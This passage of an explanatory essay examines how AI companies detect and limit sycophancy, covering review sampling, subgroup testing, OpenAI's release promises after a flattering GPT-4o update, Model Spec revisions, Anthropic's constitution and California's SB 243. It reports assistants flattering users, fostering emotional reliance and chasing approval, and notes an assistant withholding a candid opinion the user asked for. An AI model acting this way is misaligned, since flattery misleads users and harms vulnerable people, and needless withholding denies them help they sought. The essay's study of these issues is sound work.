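Users don't complain about faults they enjoy or haven't noticed, such as a restaurant booking that doesn't exist. Reviewers therefore also need to read random samples of praised and unrated conversations. But this intrudes on people's privacy, particularly when the conversations concern health or relationships, where flattery can do the most harm.

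A company can end up pursuing ratings even if it doesn't train on them. If managers judge a team by how much it reduces thumbs-down ratings, staff will tend to choose changes that make people complain less, including changes that make the assistant more flattering. Choosing among a few finished versions optimizes for ratings less strongly than thousands of training updates do, but it was enough for OpenAI to pick the version of GPT-4o that it later withdrew.

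### Checking groups of users separately

Reading a random sample of conversations does little to protect small groups. If 2% of users are especially easy to exploit, a sample of 300 conversations will include about six of theirs. Even if reviewers find no harmful replies in those six, the harm rate in that group could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below about 1%, they would have to read 300 conversations from that group and find no harmful replies.

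Companies can find hidden differences faster by sending the same request with different stored memories and comparing the replies, as Williams and colleagues did with the two versions of Mateo.

It is hard to know which groups to compare. A company that checks 200 groups, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, should expect about ten false alarms even if it treats everyone equally well. It may also miss people who are vulnerable only for a while. And keeping records of who seems vulnerable creates information that a badly trained assistant could use to target those people.

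OpenAI has tested its models on situations in which people may be vulnerable. In October 2025 it updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted, and introduces tests for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The reduction is relative, so if 1% of responses had fallen short before, 0.2–0.35% would afterwards. OpenAI judged the responses by its own standard, but that standard does not depend on whether a distressed user liked the reply.

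### What OpenAI promised about releases

After withdrawing the flattering update, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to doing so based on approximate measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and consider an extra trial phase for users who volunteer to give direct feedback. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

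Testers can notice things that nobody thought to measure, as they did in April 2025, but they also raise false alarms. Suppose ten of every 100 updates are harmful, and testers object to eight of those ten and to 18 of the 90 good ones. They would catch most of the harmful updates, but about 70% of their objections would be to good ones. A company could reasonably treat an objection as a reason to pause and run a specific test rather than as a verdict.

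Some of OpenAI's later practice is visible, including the tests for emotional reliance. In March 2026 it also published Model Spec Evals, a set of short scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's rules as possible. OpenAI says its newer models follow the rules more closely, although the comparison slightly favours them because it judges older models by rules written after their release. With only a few scenarios per rule, this kind of test would probably miss behaviour that appears only with a small group of users.

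OpenAI also keeps a public log of changes. Its *Model Release Notes* include an August 2026 revision of the Spec that clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which often lead to sycophancy.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has kept its most important promise. Blocked launches usually leave no public trace, so outsiders can't count how often OpenAI has held one back because of testers' doubts despite good A/B results. OpenAI could make this easier to check by publishing, after each major release, which objections testers raised and how it resolved them.

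### Stated policies on engagement

Companies also make public commitments about their goals. In August 2025, OpenAI said it did not measure success by time spent or clicks and cared more about whether people had done what they came for. It introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions and said it was working on measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". Two months later, its staff received a goal of increasing daily users by 5%. This was compatible with the policy, which still counted return visits as a sign of usefulness.

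By March 2026, OpenAI had gone further, stating in its Model Spec that it intended to optimize answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The company still has to decide which time is non-beneficial, because a longer conversation might help a student but trap a lonely person.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values to judge situations that instructions don't address. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

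In the new version of its Model Spec, OpenAI warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in the cases they did not fully anticipate (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model should consider how users might respond if given relevant information or a chance to think. For instance, it might point out that someone could regret sending an angry email, but leave the decision to them. Mowshowitz finds the new Spec similar in practice to the old one, and objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases.

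Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, takes a similar position on engagement. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship is good for them, not out of compulsion. It accepts reliance on Claude that people would endorse on reflection. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's document mostly sets rules for action, while Anthropic's emphasises character. Both companies still have to train their models to behave as described.

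That step can fail. *SpecEval* (2025), which examines how closely models follow their developers' published rules, cites the April 2025 update as an example because it went against the Spec's guidance on sycophancy. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the October 2026 version either, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Some gap is deliberate, since the company aims to write the Spec up to about three months ahead of its models' behaviour. But a user can't easily tell whether a model gave a flattering answer because it hasn't yet been trained to follow a rule or because a reward works against that rule.

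Laws could make such commitments enforceable, but engagement is difficult to regulate. California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026, requires operators to remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a provision that would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Proving that a chatbot encouraged more use is harder than checking whether a reminder appeared, because useful answers also encourage use.

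### The objection that this is paternalistic

Limiting users' influence gives more influence to the people who build the assistant. OpenAI acknowledges that its hands-on tests involve "judgment and taste", and a small number of employees do this testing. If millions of people prefer a warm assistant and a few testers find it cloying, it isn't obvious that the testers are right. Their job is to examine the model critically, and few of them are relying on it for support during something like a divorce.

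In the October 2026 Spec, for example, OpenAI removed whole sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious, and described this as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz thinks this was a mistake because loving humanity is more than a style. Whoever is right, the company made the choice. OpenAI does invite public comments on the Spec and has changed it in response, but the people who comment may be no more typical than the people who press thumbs-up.

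A well-meaning company can also withhold what someone has asked for. In August 2025, OpenAI said that if a user asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should help them think it through rather than give an answer. That protects people who would hand over the decision too readily, but it could frustrate someone who has thought about it for months and wants a candid second opinion.

This objection is strongest against a company that ignores its users altogether. Most of the remedies here still use what people want, but are meant to give better evidence of it than an immediate reaction does. Kindness still counts under a cap, and hindsight ratings still come from users, who know more by the time they give them.

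Companies can also let users choose how an assistant responds, as OpenAI does with its warmth settings. Under the Model Spec that OpenAI described in March 2026, an assistant could adapt its tone and style to hints in the conversation, but could change its truthfulness and objectivity only if the user explicitly asked. Someone who wanted uncritical encouragement before a job interview could ask for it and would know that it was uncritical.

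The hardest cases for this reply are people who keep their preference after reflecting on it. Many of GPT-4o's defenders had used it for months and still wanted to keep it. They would probably have rated it well in hindsight, so a company that overrode their wishes would need another reason, such as evidence that the model was harming other people.
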